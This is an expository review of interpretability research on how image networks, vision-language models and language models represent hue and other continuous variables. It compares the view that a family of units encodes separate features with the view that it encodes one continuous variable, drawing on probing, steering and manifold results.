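In InceptionV1's hue circuit, colour centre-surround units excite units for the same hue in the next layer and tend to inhibit units for similar hues. Olah and colleagues add that inhibition in early layers comes from very different hues. It shifts to similar hues in later layers because their input already separates the very different ones.

The early pattern resembles cosine weights, which a pair of opponent signals could supply. The later pattern sharpens the code. Suppose that eight hue detectors are 45 degrees apart, and that each unit in the next layer receives +1 from its own hue, −0.5 from each neighbouring hue and nothing from the rest. This multiplies the nth harmonic of the activity round the ring by

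1 − cos(n × 45°)

or 0.29, 1.00, 1.71 and 2.00 for the first four harmonics. The first harmonic, which is all that an opponent pair can hold, shrinks, while the finer ones grow or stay the same. Tuning becomes narrower and similar hues easier to tell apart.

Olah and colleagues chose these units because their circuit was simple. Units with wider hue ranges have more complicated weights. The example therefore shows that InceptionV1 contains a fairly regular hue circuit, but it does not show that one rule describes all its hue detectors.

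### A network trained for colour constancy

Single units don't show how a whole layer arranges colours, so Flachot and colleagues studied whole layers in networks trained for *colour constancy*, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under different lights. The surfaces were 1,600 Munsell chips, standard colour samples arranged by hue, lightness and chroma (distance from grey). The team rendered 446,400 images of objects in these colours under 279 natural lights and converted them into the signals of the human eye's three cone types. Each network had to identify the exact chip.

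The networks couldn't get the answer from the pixels alone, because neighbouring chips were typically 7.3 CIELAB units apart, while the standard deviation of the lights' colours was 8.55 units. They had to account for the light, and they did this well, even for lights that weren't in their training data.

The simplest network, DeepCC, had three convolutional layers and two further layers of 250 units. It learned to represent surface colours along dimensions that resemble human hue, lightness and chroma. In training, each of the 1,600 chips was its own class, and confusing two neighbouring reds was penalised as much as confusing red with green. The smooth arrangement must therefore have come from the images, in which similar chips look similar. This favours the one-variable view, since the network arranged colours smoothly even though it was trained on separate categories.

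However, custom versions of ResNet also performed well, even though their representations were more complex and did not follow the human colour dimensions. A smooth colour space is one way to solve the problem, but networks do not require it.

### Colour categories in an object-recognition network

de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, found the best evidence for categories. They adapted a test that earlier researchers had used on pigeons. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, froze its weights, and replaced its output layer with one that sorted coloured words into a few classes. Each class was trained on a narrow band of hues. The team then tested the whole hue circle to find the borders where the answer changed from one class to the next.

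They repeated this many times, shifting the training bands a little further round the circle and using four to nine classes. If the network treated all hues alike, the borders should move with the bands. Instead, the borders largely stayed in place, and the combined runs showed seven preferred border positions.

For each pair of runs, the team found the shift that best aligned their borders. The distribution of these shifts overlapped by 74% with that of a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48% with that of a simulation in which borders moved with the bands. It differed significantly from both, so the borders did not simply follow the bands, but they were not completely fixed either.

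Several further tests support the borders:

- An evolutionary search started from random sets of seven borders and kept those within which a new output layer learned fastest. In 12 runs it found nearly the same borders, except between green and turquoise.
- Ten people matched colours in a similar task. Their borders largely agreed with the network's, with narrow categories between red and yellow and the broadest one in green.
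- A ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs to tell natural from man-made scenes didn't divide the hues in a human-like way, though some of its borders also stayed put.

The last result suggests that recognising objects encourages these particular categories. The colours in the photographs also contribute, since grouping ImageNet's colours with a standard clustering algorithm partly reproduced the borders. The experiment involved no colour names, so categories like these can form without language.

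### Do borders break the circle or stretch it?

Separate features would produce fixed borders between colours, but so would a single unevenly stretched loop. Suppose the activation vector moves 10 units as the hue goes from 60 to 120 degrees: 1 unit between 60 and 80, 8 units between 80 and 90, and 1 unit between 90 and 120. A classifier trained on hues of 65 and 110 degrees, which assigns every other hue to the example with the nearer activation, puts its border at 84.9 degrees. Raising both examples by 10 degrees moves the border only half a degree, to 85.5. If the activations were evenly spaced by hue, the border would move the full 10 degrees.

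The vectors in this example vary continuously, since every hue has its own vector and neighbouring hues have neighbouring vectors. The simulation with moving borders tests whether hues are spaced evenly around a circle, and de Vries and colleagues' results count against even spacing but not against a smooth variable. The differences in strength between the borders, including the weak border between green and turquoise, also fit a loop stretched by different amounts in different places.

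The categories could replace the continuous variable only if the network lost the differences between hues within a category, or jumped from one category to the next with nothing in between. In another experiment, de Vries and colleagues trained output layers on 14 kinds of drawn object, each in its own narrow band of hues, with two bands per category. Recognition stayed high for hues across the whole category and in most cases fell steeply outside it. The classifier apparently used shape to separate the two objects that shared a category. These results show that the network represents hues within a category similarly. It may still represent finer differences between them, but the classifier had little need for those because it could use shape.

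The seven categories also do not correspond to seven units. The new output layer could weigh every unit in the final layer, so the borders are a property of the whole layer. Counting seven features would give the number of regions on the loop, but not the number of detectors that cover it.

### The warped hue loop in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, so they learn colour names as well as colours. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They showed each model a square in each of 100 hues spaced evenly round the HSV circle. For each hue, they averaged the activation vectors that the image part of the model passes to the language part. They then subtracted the overall mean from each average and scaled the result to length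 one.

The vectors formed a closed loop, with the greens bunched together. The similarity between two hues fell steadily until they were 90 degrees apart, reached a minimum at a wider separation, and then rose again. On a flat circle, similarity would be the cosine of the hue difference and would keep falling until 180 degrees. This rise means that the loop has higher harmonics, like those found for curves in InceptionV1 and for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three models had nearly the same pattern of similarities between hues, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98.

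The same models can also appear to have separate colour features. Savietto and colleagues made vectors for 36 objects, one for each combination of six colours and six shapes. Two objects had more similar vectors if they shared a colour, and it made little difference which colour they shared. Tests with 100 hues show that the colours form a loop, but testing only six well-separated colours could suggest that the model has six separate colour features.

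The loop predicts some of the models' behaviour better than the HSV circle does. In one task, a model had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most similar to a target. Its confidence was defined as the score of its chosen answer minus the average score of the others. Similarity between hue vectors correlated with confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance in HSV hue. The two measures predicted the choice itself about equally well, with accuracies between 67% and 75%.

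It is less clear why the greens bunch together. Savietto and colleagues describe the loop as warped by language, but in their conclusion they leave open whether the language model's vocabulary causes this. A simpler possible explanation is that the HSV circle is a poor measure of how different two colours look. At full saturation, the 40 degrees centred on pure green cover about 27 CIELAB units, while the 40 degrees from reddish orange to yellow cover about 95. The two stretches are equally long in the red, green and blue values that a model receives.

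A model that spaced hues by how different they look to people would therefore bunch the greens too, without any influence from words. The object-recognition network of de Vries and colleagues, which had no language training, also had a broad green category. Comparing distances between the hue vectors with CIELAB distances would help separate the two explanations. If language warps the loop, hues should be closer together within a named category, and further apart across its borders, than CIELAB predicts.

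### Comparing vision encoders with human colour naming

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, made this kind of correction for eleven *vision encoders*, networks that turn images into vectors for other uses. Their human reference was COLIBRI, a model of colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. It gives each colour a degree of membership in each of 86 categories, so a colour between green and blue belongs partly to both.

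COLIBRI divides hue into nine overlapping ranges. Membership in each range rises to a peak or plateau and then falls, so the ranges are mathematically nine tuning curves around a circle. Human colour categories can therefore be described in the same two ways as the curve detectors, either as a list of overlapping ranges or as a position on a loop.

Igali and Shamoi showed the encoders 330 Munsell chips, as flat patches and as shaded spheres. They calculated how different each pair of chips was to the encoder and to COLIBRI, and correlated the two sets of differences. Since COLIBRI and CIELAB partly agree, they then removed what CIELAB distance could explain:

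p = (r_mc − r_ml r_cl) / √((1 − r_ml²)(1 − r_cl²))

Here r is a rank correlation, and m, c and l stand for the model, COLIBRI and CIELAB. A positive p means that the encoder matches human naming more closely than colour distance alone would predict. A separate score measured how well automatic clusters of the encoder's vectors matched the most strongly applicable COLIBRI categories. The results for the spheres were:

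| Training | Encoders | Match with categories | Correlation with COLIBRI | After removing CIELAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding hidden parts of images | 2 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.67 | 0.46–0.47 |
| Self-distillation (no labels) | 2 | 0.28–0.35 | 0.55–0.58 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Matching images with text | 5 | 0.27–0.34 | 0.44–0.56 | −0.03–0.28 |
| Object labels | 2 | 0.29–0.33 | 0.46–0.56 | 0.16–0.24 |

The encoders' category scores are nearly the same, but their graded scores differ. The two encoders that matched human naming best were *masked autoencoders*, which learn by filling in missing parts of images, without any text. Encoders trained on text did no better than the rest, which doesn't fit well with the idea that language gives networks human-like colour categories. The encoders also differed in data, size and other details, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training task.

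A possible reason is that many encoders lose colour information in their later layers. When activations were averaged over the image, the early layers of all eleven encoders matched COLIBRI to some extent. The match weakened towards the output in every encoder except the masked autoencoders, whose training task of rebuilding pixels requires colour information.

The result also depends on which human data the networks are compared with. Igali and Shamoi cite a comparison of sixteen networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, in which CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, best reproduced people's judgements of how similar colours look. An encoder can apparently match the fine distances people see between colours without being the best match for how they name them.

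### Colour solids in image generators

Image generators are the clearest example of a continuous colour code. Many work on images compressed by a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that turns an image into a grid of short vectors and back. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) passed 400 plain colours through the VAE of the image generator FLUX.1 and averaged the vectors for each colour. Three dimensions accounted for 100% of the variance. One ran from dark to light. In the plane formed by the other two, hue was the angle and saturation was the distance from the centre. Together, the colours roughly formed two cones joined at their bases, with black and white at the tips.

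Pach and colleagues read colours from these coordinates with a simple formula that interpolates between eight reference colours. For 26 pictures of plain walls, the average colour read this way at the end of generation was within 7 units of the true one on CIEDE2000, a refined version of CIELAB distance. The VAEs of three other generators arranged colours similarly.

This is a clear case of hue as one variable, but it is less surprising than it looks. Plain colours differ only in their red, green and blue values, which a VAE is trained to reproduce. Even an exact linear copy of those values would fill three dimensions and, viewed along the line from black to white, would show the hues in order round the edge. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) offers a more general explanation, that VAEs trained on natural images align with lightness and opponent-colour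 axes because of the statistics of those images. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) tested 300 plain colours and also found lightness and chromatic colour along separate directions, in a VAE with only four channels.

This difference from hue-tuned units is consistent with the earlier explanation of tiling. A VAE's vectors can contain negative numbers, unlike ReLU activations, and often have few channels, so two opponent coordinates are a natural way to encode hue.

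Goodfire's overview cites Flachot and colleagues, Pach and colleagues, and Yeh and colleagues (2025) as evidence that image models represent colours on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. This describes the VAEs and DeepCC well, but in one of the cited papers, ResNets trained on the same colour-constancy task as DeepCC are an exception.

### Hue as an approximate symmetry

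Equivariance is defined with respect to a transformation of the input. Rotating a picture by 36 degrees is unambiguous, but the effect of rotating its hues by 60 degrees depends on the colour space. In HSV, six such rotations lead from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red, each along one edge of the RGB cube. These steps are unequal in CIELAB, where the distance from blue to magenta is 58 units and the distance from cyan to blue is 169. Lightness also changes, from 97 for yellow to 32 for blue.

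The network's representation is also less symmetric. Reordering units or rotating planes in activation space doesn't change the similarity between any two activation vectors. If a hue shift acted on a layer in either way, the similarity of two hues would depend only on the angle between them on the hue circle. In the vision-language models, two greens are more similar than two oranges separated by the same angle, so similarity also depends on which hues are compared.

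One could rescale hue so that equal steps move the activation vector by equal amounts. This would remove the bunching, but the loop might still bend more sharply in some places than in others. The new scale would also be derived from the network being studied, so it might not fit another network.

Treating hues unequally is useful for networks trained on photographs. Rotating a curve by 120 degrees gives another ordinary curve, but rotating a yellow banana's hue by 120 degrees gives an unusual cyan one. Unequal treatment weakens the many-features view's description of a family as copies of one template, because understanding the green detector doesn't establish that the orange one has the same tuning width or weights. It weakens the one-variable view less, because a loop can be stretched and bent while keeping the hues in order.

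## Colour in language models

An image network receives colour as pixel values, so a smooth arrangement of hues could carry over from its input. A text-only language model receives only text, such as colour names, sentences about coloured things and numerical colour codes. It has no convolutional filters that could combine red, green and blue values into a family of hue detectors, and the arbitrary ID numbers in its input make "red" no closer to "orange" than to "Tuesday". If such a model arranges colours by hue, it must have learned the arrangement from text.

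### Colour names and the distances people see

The usual starting point is *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* by Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021). They took a survey in which 51 people gave one-word names to 330 Munsell chips, and placed each name in CIELAB at the average colour of its chips. They then ran the 18 most common names through the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. To keep the context constant, they averaged each name's activation vector over 366 sentences such as "the skirt is red", using the same objects for every colour.

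The two sets of positions have different numbers of dimensions, so one can't compare them directly. *Representational similarity analysis* instead compares how similar the colours are to each other within each set. Suppose that violet, pink, brown and green are increasingly different from purple in CIELAB, but the order in the model is violet, brown, pink and green. The two rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs of colours and disagree on one, so the score, Kendall's τ, is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

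The best layer of BERT scored 0.24, and the best layer of ELECTRA scored 0.23. A τ of 0.24 means the model and CIELAB agree on 62% of such comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The match is weak, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Smaller versions of BERT matched less well. Simple counts of which words occur near a colour name scored up to 0.17, and fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23.

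Most of the agreement between BERT and CIELAB came from broad groups of colours. Violet's nearest neighbours in both included purple, lavender, pink and orange, for example, but the order within such groups didn't match consistently. A model that only sorted colour words into a few loose groups could produce the same result.

The models' representations of warm colours, such as red, orange and yellow, matched CIELAB better than those of cool colours. Earlier research had found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they care about are often warm-coloured and backgrounds are often cool. Abdou and colleagues suspect that text reflects this bias. The match was also poorer for words that often occur in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better for words that often directly modify a noun.

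A second test used a *linear probe*, a weighted sum trained to predict a chip's CIELAB coordinates from the model's activations. The probes did much better than expected from the similarity scores. BERT's probe explained 76% of the variance and ELECTRA's 78%, after subtracting the share a probe explained on shuffled colours.

This is weaker evidence for a continuous colour space than it looks, because the in-between colours came from the people in the survey. A chip has no word of its own, so the researchers averaged the vectors of the names people gave it. If 30 people called a chip green and 21 called it blue, its vector was 0.59 times "green" plus 0.41 times "blue", and a linear probe will place that mixture between the two colours. It could do so even if each name had a random vector, because the naming proportions already contain a good deal of information about the colour. Shuffling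 the colours doesn't control for this, since it also breaks the link between colours and names. The simple word counts reached 70–72% on the same test.

The probe results therefore fit a list of named categories as well as they fit a continuous variable. A harder test would be to leave out every chip that anyone called "turquoise", then check whether the probe could still place the word.

### Naming colours from a new region

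Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, held out whole regions of colour space in this way. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a prompt that paired RGB codes with names for six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region, such as the area around red. The models then had to name a colour outside that region, such as navy blue, from its RGB code.

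A model could succeed by remembering colour tables from the web. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the colour space, so that "red" belonged to a different code but all the distances between colours stayed the same. In another version they assigned the names at random. GPT-3 named 23% of the colours correctly in the original space, 21% in the rotated ones and 11% in the random one. (These figures are from the paper's table, but its text gives more than 40%.) No version of GPT-2 got above 11% in any of these spaces.

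GPT-3 evidently encoded how colour names relate to one another, since memorised codes were useless after a rotation. Its mistakes were moderate, on average 96 RGB units from the right colour, compared with 175 for a randomly chosen colour name. But the scoring accepted any part of the correct name, so "red" counted for "deep tuscan red", and a model that always picked the nearest of the six basic colours would have been marked correct fairly often. The pattern was the same when only exact names counted, which suggests that GPT-3 had more than six categories but doesn't show that it represented colours between the names.

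Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, used 953,522 colour descriptions invented by internet users, such as "mysterious skyscape", rather than single words. Probes fitted these descriptions poorly, and the more subjective the description, the worse the fit. The models did much better at completing comparisons, such as whether "rotten meat red" is darker or lighter than "ripe red pepper".

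In one of their smaller tests, on descriptions of yellows, the match with colour space was 0.81 for names about the sun, 0.74 for names about bananas and 0.53 for names about taxis. It fell to 0.45 when all three groups were combined. If every description activated one shared colour variable, the same linear map should have worked for all of them. Loyola and colleagues think each group has an anchor word, which the rest of the description modifies slightly. This is closer to a set of categories with local variation than to a single variable. The evidence comes from only one cluster of yellows, though, and small groups may simply be easier to fit.

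### Alignment by layer and across languages

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) separated two questions that the earlier work had left together. They asked in which layers a model's colour similarities match CIELAB, and whether those similarities stay the same when the colours are described in another language. They tested five text-only models and one vision-language model on two collections of colour descriptions. One has 8,521 practical descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, and the other has 21,364 inventive ones, such as "garden's darkest night", in six.

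Their main measure, *centred kernel alignment*, compares two tables of how similar each pair of colours is, one for the model and one for CIELAB. It subtracts the averages, multiplies the tables cell by cell and adds up the products, then scales the result so that identical tables give 1 and unrelated ones give roughly 0. To compare languages, the researchers replaced the CIELAB table with the model's own table for the same colours in another language.

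| Model | Best match with CIELAB (layer) | Final layer | Best match with a basic colour term | Best match without one | Match between languages, layer 0 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 (1) | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 (1) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 (0) | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 (0) | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
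| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 (0) | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The CIELAB columns are for practical descriptions in English. The match with CIELAB is weak everywhere and drops towards the output. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language, partly shared between languages, but not a geometry of colour perception.

According to the abstract, the match with CIELAB is best in "intermediate layers", but in these results it is best at layer 0, which contains only the fixed vectors of word fragments, before the model has combined them. The researchers averaged these vectors over each description, so "dark green" and "light green" get similar averages because they share a word. Their colours are also similar, so the shared word is enough to raise the score. The split by basic colour terms supports this explanation, because descriptions that contain a word like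 "red" or "green" matched CIELAB about four times as well as those that don't (the Gemma 2 2B figures come from only 27 descriptions of each kind). Most of the measured alignment could therefore come from named categories.

The languages appear to agree with each other much better than any of them agrees with CIELAB, but the two kinds of score aren't quite comparable, because small samples raise the measure. With only 122 descriptions instead of up to 1,000, Llama's final-layer match with CIELAB doubled from 0.07 to 0.14. Most pairs of languages can share at most a few hundred colours, so some of the gap may be due to sample size. The scores between languages are also averages over all pairs, so they can't show whether a model separates the blues more in Russian than in English. A model that organised colours by name should do this, because Russian has separate basic words for dark and light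 blue.

The researchers also trained probes on tasks such as telling warm colours from cool ones. Mistral's best layer, the sixth, reached 96.7% on this task, which requires little more than knowing that "red" and "orange" are warm words. Loyola and colleagues argue that layers that match CIELAB better also do better on such tasks, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they computed were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold.

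A model that scores low against CIELAB could still organise colours by how people name them, rather than by how different they look. Igali and Shamoi measured the distinction between naming and perceived difference in vision encoders.

### How text alone can produce a colour circle

Some studies of colour words do report a circle. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that colours in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models seem to form a cycle of hues. The colours do not follow RGB values or wavelength. Ordering them by wavelength would put red and violet at opposite ends of a line.

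Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that such a circle can have a simpler origin than a continuous hue variable. They studied word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The dot product of two vectors approximates how strongly the two words are associated.

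Take six colour words in the order of the colour wheel: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. Suppose each has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the other three. If six vectors have dot products equal to these associations, then after subtracting their average, 75% of their variance lies in a single plane. They form a circle there in the same order, so principal component analysis would display a colour wheel. The remaining 25% of the variance is in the second harmonic.

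The circle appears because the association between two words depends only on how many steps apart they are on the wheel. Karkada and colleagues proved that any evenly spaced set of words with this symmetry has vectors made of cosines and sines, and that the associations determine the size of each harmonic.

The six-word example contains six separate words with graded similarities, and nothing in it represents a hue between red and yellow. Its circle therefore fits the many-features view as well as the one-variable view. As with the curve detectors, harmonics don't help to choose between the two views. The calculation also shows why a few dozen colour names are a poor test, since even if they line up neatly, they can't show that the model represents the hues in between.

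Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on months, years and places, and mention the colour wheel only as another periodic case. The theory probably fits colour words less exactly, because they are not evenly spaced in hue. The better match for warm colours also suggests that text describes some parts of the wheel differently from others. Colour words probably form a distorted loop, perhaps like the one Savietto and colleagues found in vision-language models, where the greens bunch together.

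The continuous variable still matters under the text explanation. In one experiment, the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle. Words like "ski" and "beach" also depend on the time of year, and their associations with the months were enough to restore the order. Words for objects such as lemons, grass and blood could connect colour words in the same way. On this account, a continuous variable in the world shapes the associations of thousands of words, but the model may have only a set of points arranged according to that variable.

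The same theory also limits what we can conclude from probes. Karkada and colleagues showed that a linear probe can recover a word's position from such vectors, even from only their largest components. But a word-embedding model is essentially a table of vectors, with no later layers that could use the position. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it.

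### The colour surface in Llama 3.1 8B

Hex codes avoid the shortage of colour names because they can specify about 16.7 million colours, nearly all of which have no common name. A hex code gives a colour's red, green and blue values in six characters. For instance, #FF8000 is orange, with red at its maximum of 255, green at 128 and blue at 0.

Bhalla and colleagues put about 900 hex colour codes into the sentence "The hex code … is for the color" and recorded Llama's layer 19 activations at the last word. In a principal component analysis, the colours lay on a *paraboloid*, a surface shaped like a rounded bowl. Hue runs round it in a circle, and lightness is another dimension. Colours close together on the surface look similar.

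This is stronger evidence for a continuous variable than any of the results with colour names. Word associations can't easily explain it, because most individual codes are rare and Llama has to compute the colour from the characters. Similar colours can also have dissimilar codes. #7F0000 and #800000 are nearly the same dark red, so a smooth surface has to put them side by side, but both characters that specify the red value differ. Some codes appear in colour tables on the web, so Llama may have memorised part of the sample.

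There is another possible explanation, however. The prompt stops just before the colour name, so the activations at that point are used to predict the next word. As the codes move from green to blue, Llama may assign steadily less probability to "green" and more to "blue". The activations would then change smoothly even if they encoded only the relative probability of the two names. Using a prompt that doesn't call for a colour name, such as a question about which of two codes is lighter, would help distinguish the two explanations.

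A paraboloid also has only two dimensions, while hex codes vary in three. Either the third variable is in components outside the plotted surface, or Llama represents it less clearly at this point. Llama might also not use a surface found by principal component analysis, just as a model might not use a position found by a probe. Ruling this out requires changing the activations, as Bhalla and colleagues did by steering along the surface.

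The multilingual study found almost no match with CIELAB in the late layers of the same model, but this need not conflict with the surface, because the two studies isolated colour to very different degrees. Bhalla and colleagues changed only the code within a fixed sentence, so most of the variation in the activations was related to colour. The multilingual study's descriptions, even the practical ones, also differ in length, grammar and subject, and centred kernel alignment counts all of those differences. It could easily miss a colour surface that occupies a few of Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

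The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on layer 19 divide the surface into parts that don't correspond neatly to named colours. They chose the three dictionary entries that best covered the surface and compared several ways of displaying them. Projecting Llama's activations onto the space spanned by the three entries' directions recovered the continuous surface best. Using the entries' own activations as coordinates worked less well. The dictionary thus contains directions that span much of the surface, but the SAE's activations don't preserve the surface's shape.

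With more entries, the SAE rebuilds the colour surface out of roughly flat pieces. The tuning curves of these entries over hue show what the researchers call mixed selectivity, so the entries do not simply divide the hue circle into separate ranges. This is some evidence against Llama storing colours only as named categories, which might have produced one entry for reds, another for oranges and so on. However, the SAEs also fragmented Llama's other continuous variables. The same paper's method for regrouping entries found colour as a distinct group, without using labels, in an SAE with 32,768 entries.

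## What changing the activations shows

The two views also lead to different predictions about what happens when someone changes a network's activations. If a family is a set of separate features, increasing one feature should produce the value it represents and little else. If the family encodes one continuous variable, changing the value means moving the activations along the loop, and moving them in a straight line may produce activations that the network never normally has.

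### Finding a structure and showing that the network uses it

A structure can exist in a network's activations without affecting the output. GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, but when Engels and colleagues asked it 49 questions such as "Which day comes two days after Monday?", it got 8 right, about what guessing would give. They also cite earlier work in which GPT-2's representations of the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U shape that had no causal effect on its answers.

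Researchers can also find a real quantity and misdescribe its form. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count on a winding curve. A linear probe still reads the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so the probe's result alone might suggest that the count lies along one direction.

Researchers test what a network uses by changing its activations partway through and letting the later layers run as usual. They can delete part of an activation vector (*ablation*), replace it with the corresponding part from another input (*patching*), or push it towards a chosen value (*steering*). But ablating the units in an image classifier that are most selective for a class doesn't reliably make the network worse at recognising that class.

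### What the views predict

Suppose a researcher wants to turn a curve from 0 to 108 degrees in the ten-detector code. Halfway along the loop is the code for 54 degrees, which has 0.81 at the 36-degree and 72-degree detectors and zero elsewhere. The midpoint of a straight line between the endpoints instead has 0.50 at the 0-degree and 108-degree detectors and 0.15 at each of their neighbours.

No single curve produces that second pattern. If the family is one continuous variable, this pattern is off the manifold, so later layers may handle it badly. If the family is many features, the pattern validly represents two faint curves, and the straight path fades one curve out while fading the other in. Under both views, the straight path should skip the orientations in between. The views differ on whether the result is a clean mixture or a malfunction.

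Raising a single detector can be a weak test of whether a family is many features or one continuous variable. If nothing else is active, setting the 36-degree detector to 1 gives a vector close to the natural code for a 36-degree curve. The change should distort the activations more if it is very large or if another orientation is already present.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its mathematical model of steering that outputs become less reliable the further the activations move from their normal range. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of artificial manifolds and found that steering in a straight line failed when the curvature was high, and that stronger pushes made this worse. But the experiment measured how far the points strayed, so it can't show how a trained network would respond to them.

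### Moving a weekday round its circle

Engels and colleagues gave the earlier demonstration with real language models. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which could do the calendar arithmetic fairly well, unlike GPT-2. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. They fitted a circle to the activations at the name of the starting day or month. They then moved the point on the circle to a different day and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did, so two numbers contained nearly all the information the model needed about the starting day.

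They also tried points off the circle, at 100 angles and at distances from the centre of zero to twice the radius. They concluded from Mistral's top answers that the angle encodes the day. Moving off the curve therefore doesn't always spoil the result, at least judging by the model's top answer and ignoring its confidence.

Researchers can also find the circle without training a probe on the order of the days. Engels and colleagues repeated the test in Mistral with a plane they had found by clustering SAE features. In layer 8, where they had trained the SAE, the plane had a slightly smaller average effect than the fitted circle on the difference between the scores of the old and new answers (2.01 instead of 2.58). But when they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane still had an effect of 2.32 and the fitted circle had almost none. A group of SAE features can thus give good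 control over a continuous variable, even if no single feature represents all of it.

### Colour names and temperature words

Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along the colour surface they had found with hex codes. They sorted the codes by hue into five to ten bins and averaged the layer 19 activations in each bin. They then took one prompt near the middle of the range, shifted its activation through these averages in short straight steps, and recorded the probabilities of seven colour names, from "red" to "purple". The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably.

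So the surface affects which name Llama predicts, but it could still represent only the relative odds of a few names rather than hue. The researchers tracked "green" and "blue" but no name for the colours between them. There would have been better evidence for a continuous hue if the model had favoured "turquoise" halfway, even with no average taken from turquoise codes.

The temperature test partly avoids this problem. Bhalla and colleagues found the temperature curve in sentences ending in "degrees Fahrenheit outside", where the next word needn't describe the temperature. For the steering test, they added ", which is" to the prompt and measured the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning", which again shifted smoothly. The activations came from numbers but the effect appeared in words, which is hard to explain if the curve only records the next word's probabilities.

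Both results appear as plots without a score. Every step was short, so the experiment didn't test moving from one end of the range to the other in a single step.

### Along the curve or straight across

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) make that comparison the main subject of *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B four kinds of question, about weekdays, months, letters ("What is four letters after m?") and people's ages. For each answer, they averaged the layer 28 activations over all the questions with that answer, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same with the model's output probabilities to get a second curve, which traces the model's normal outputs.

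For every pair of answers, such as Monday and Thursday, the researchers then replaced the activations with 50 points along the first curve or 50 along a straight line. On the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight line, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

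To measure how unnatural an output distribution p was, they took its distance from the nearest distribution q on the curve of normal outputs:

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

This distance is zero if p and q are identical and grows as they overlap less. Summed over the path, it was on average 2.8 times as large for straight steering.

The researchers also ran a test in the opposite direction, in which they chose a path along the curve of normal outputs and had an optimiser search for activations that would produce it. The paths it found resembled the activation curve more closely than straight lines did, even though it could have found quite different activations.

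| Task | Output deviation, along the curve | Output deviation, straight line | Optimised path's fit to the curve (R²) | Straight line's fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is good evidence that position on the curve controls the output. It is weaker evidence against the many-features view than it looks, because the curve runs through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, and a model given its typical activation for Tuesday should answer "Tuesday" on either view. The many-features view also predicts the jumps, since moving along a straight line from Monday to Thursday weakens the Monday feature and strengthens the Thursday feature.

 

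Halving two intact features could also explain the unrelated words, without any special damage from leaving a manifold. Suppose that "Monday" scores 15 points above each of the model's roughly 128,000 other word fragments. Probability is proportional to the exponential of the score, so "Monday" gets 96% of the total. If "Monday" and "Thursday" each lead by only 7.5 points at the midpoint, they get less than 3% between them, and the other fragments get the rest.

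A harder test would be to fit the curve without ages 40 to 45, steer across the gap, and see whether the model still names the missing ages in order. A list of features for the remaining ages would give little reason to expect this result.

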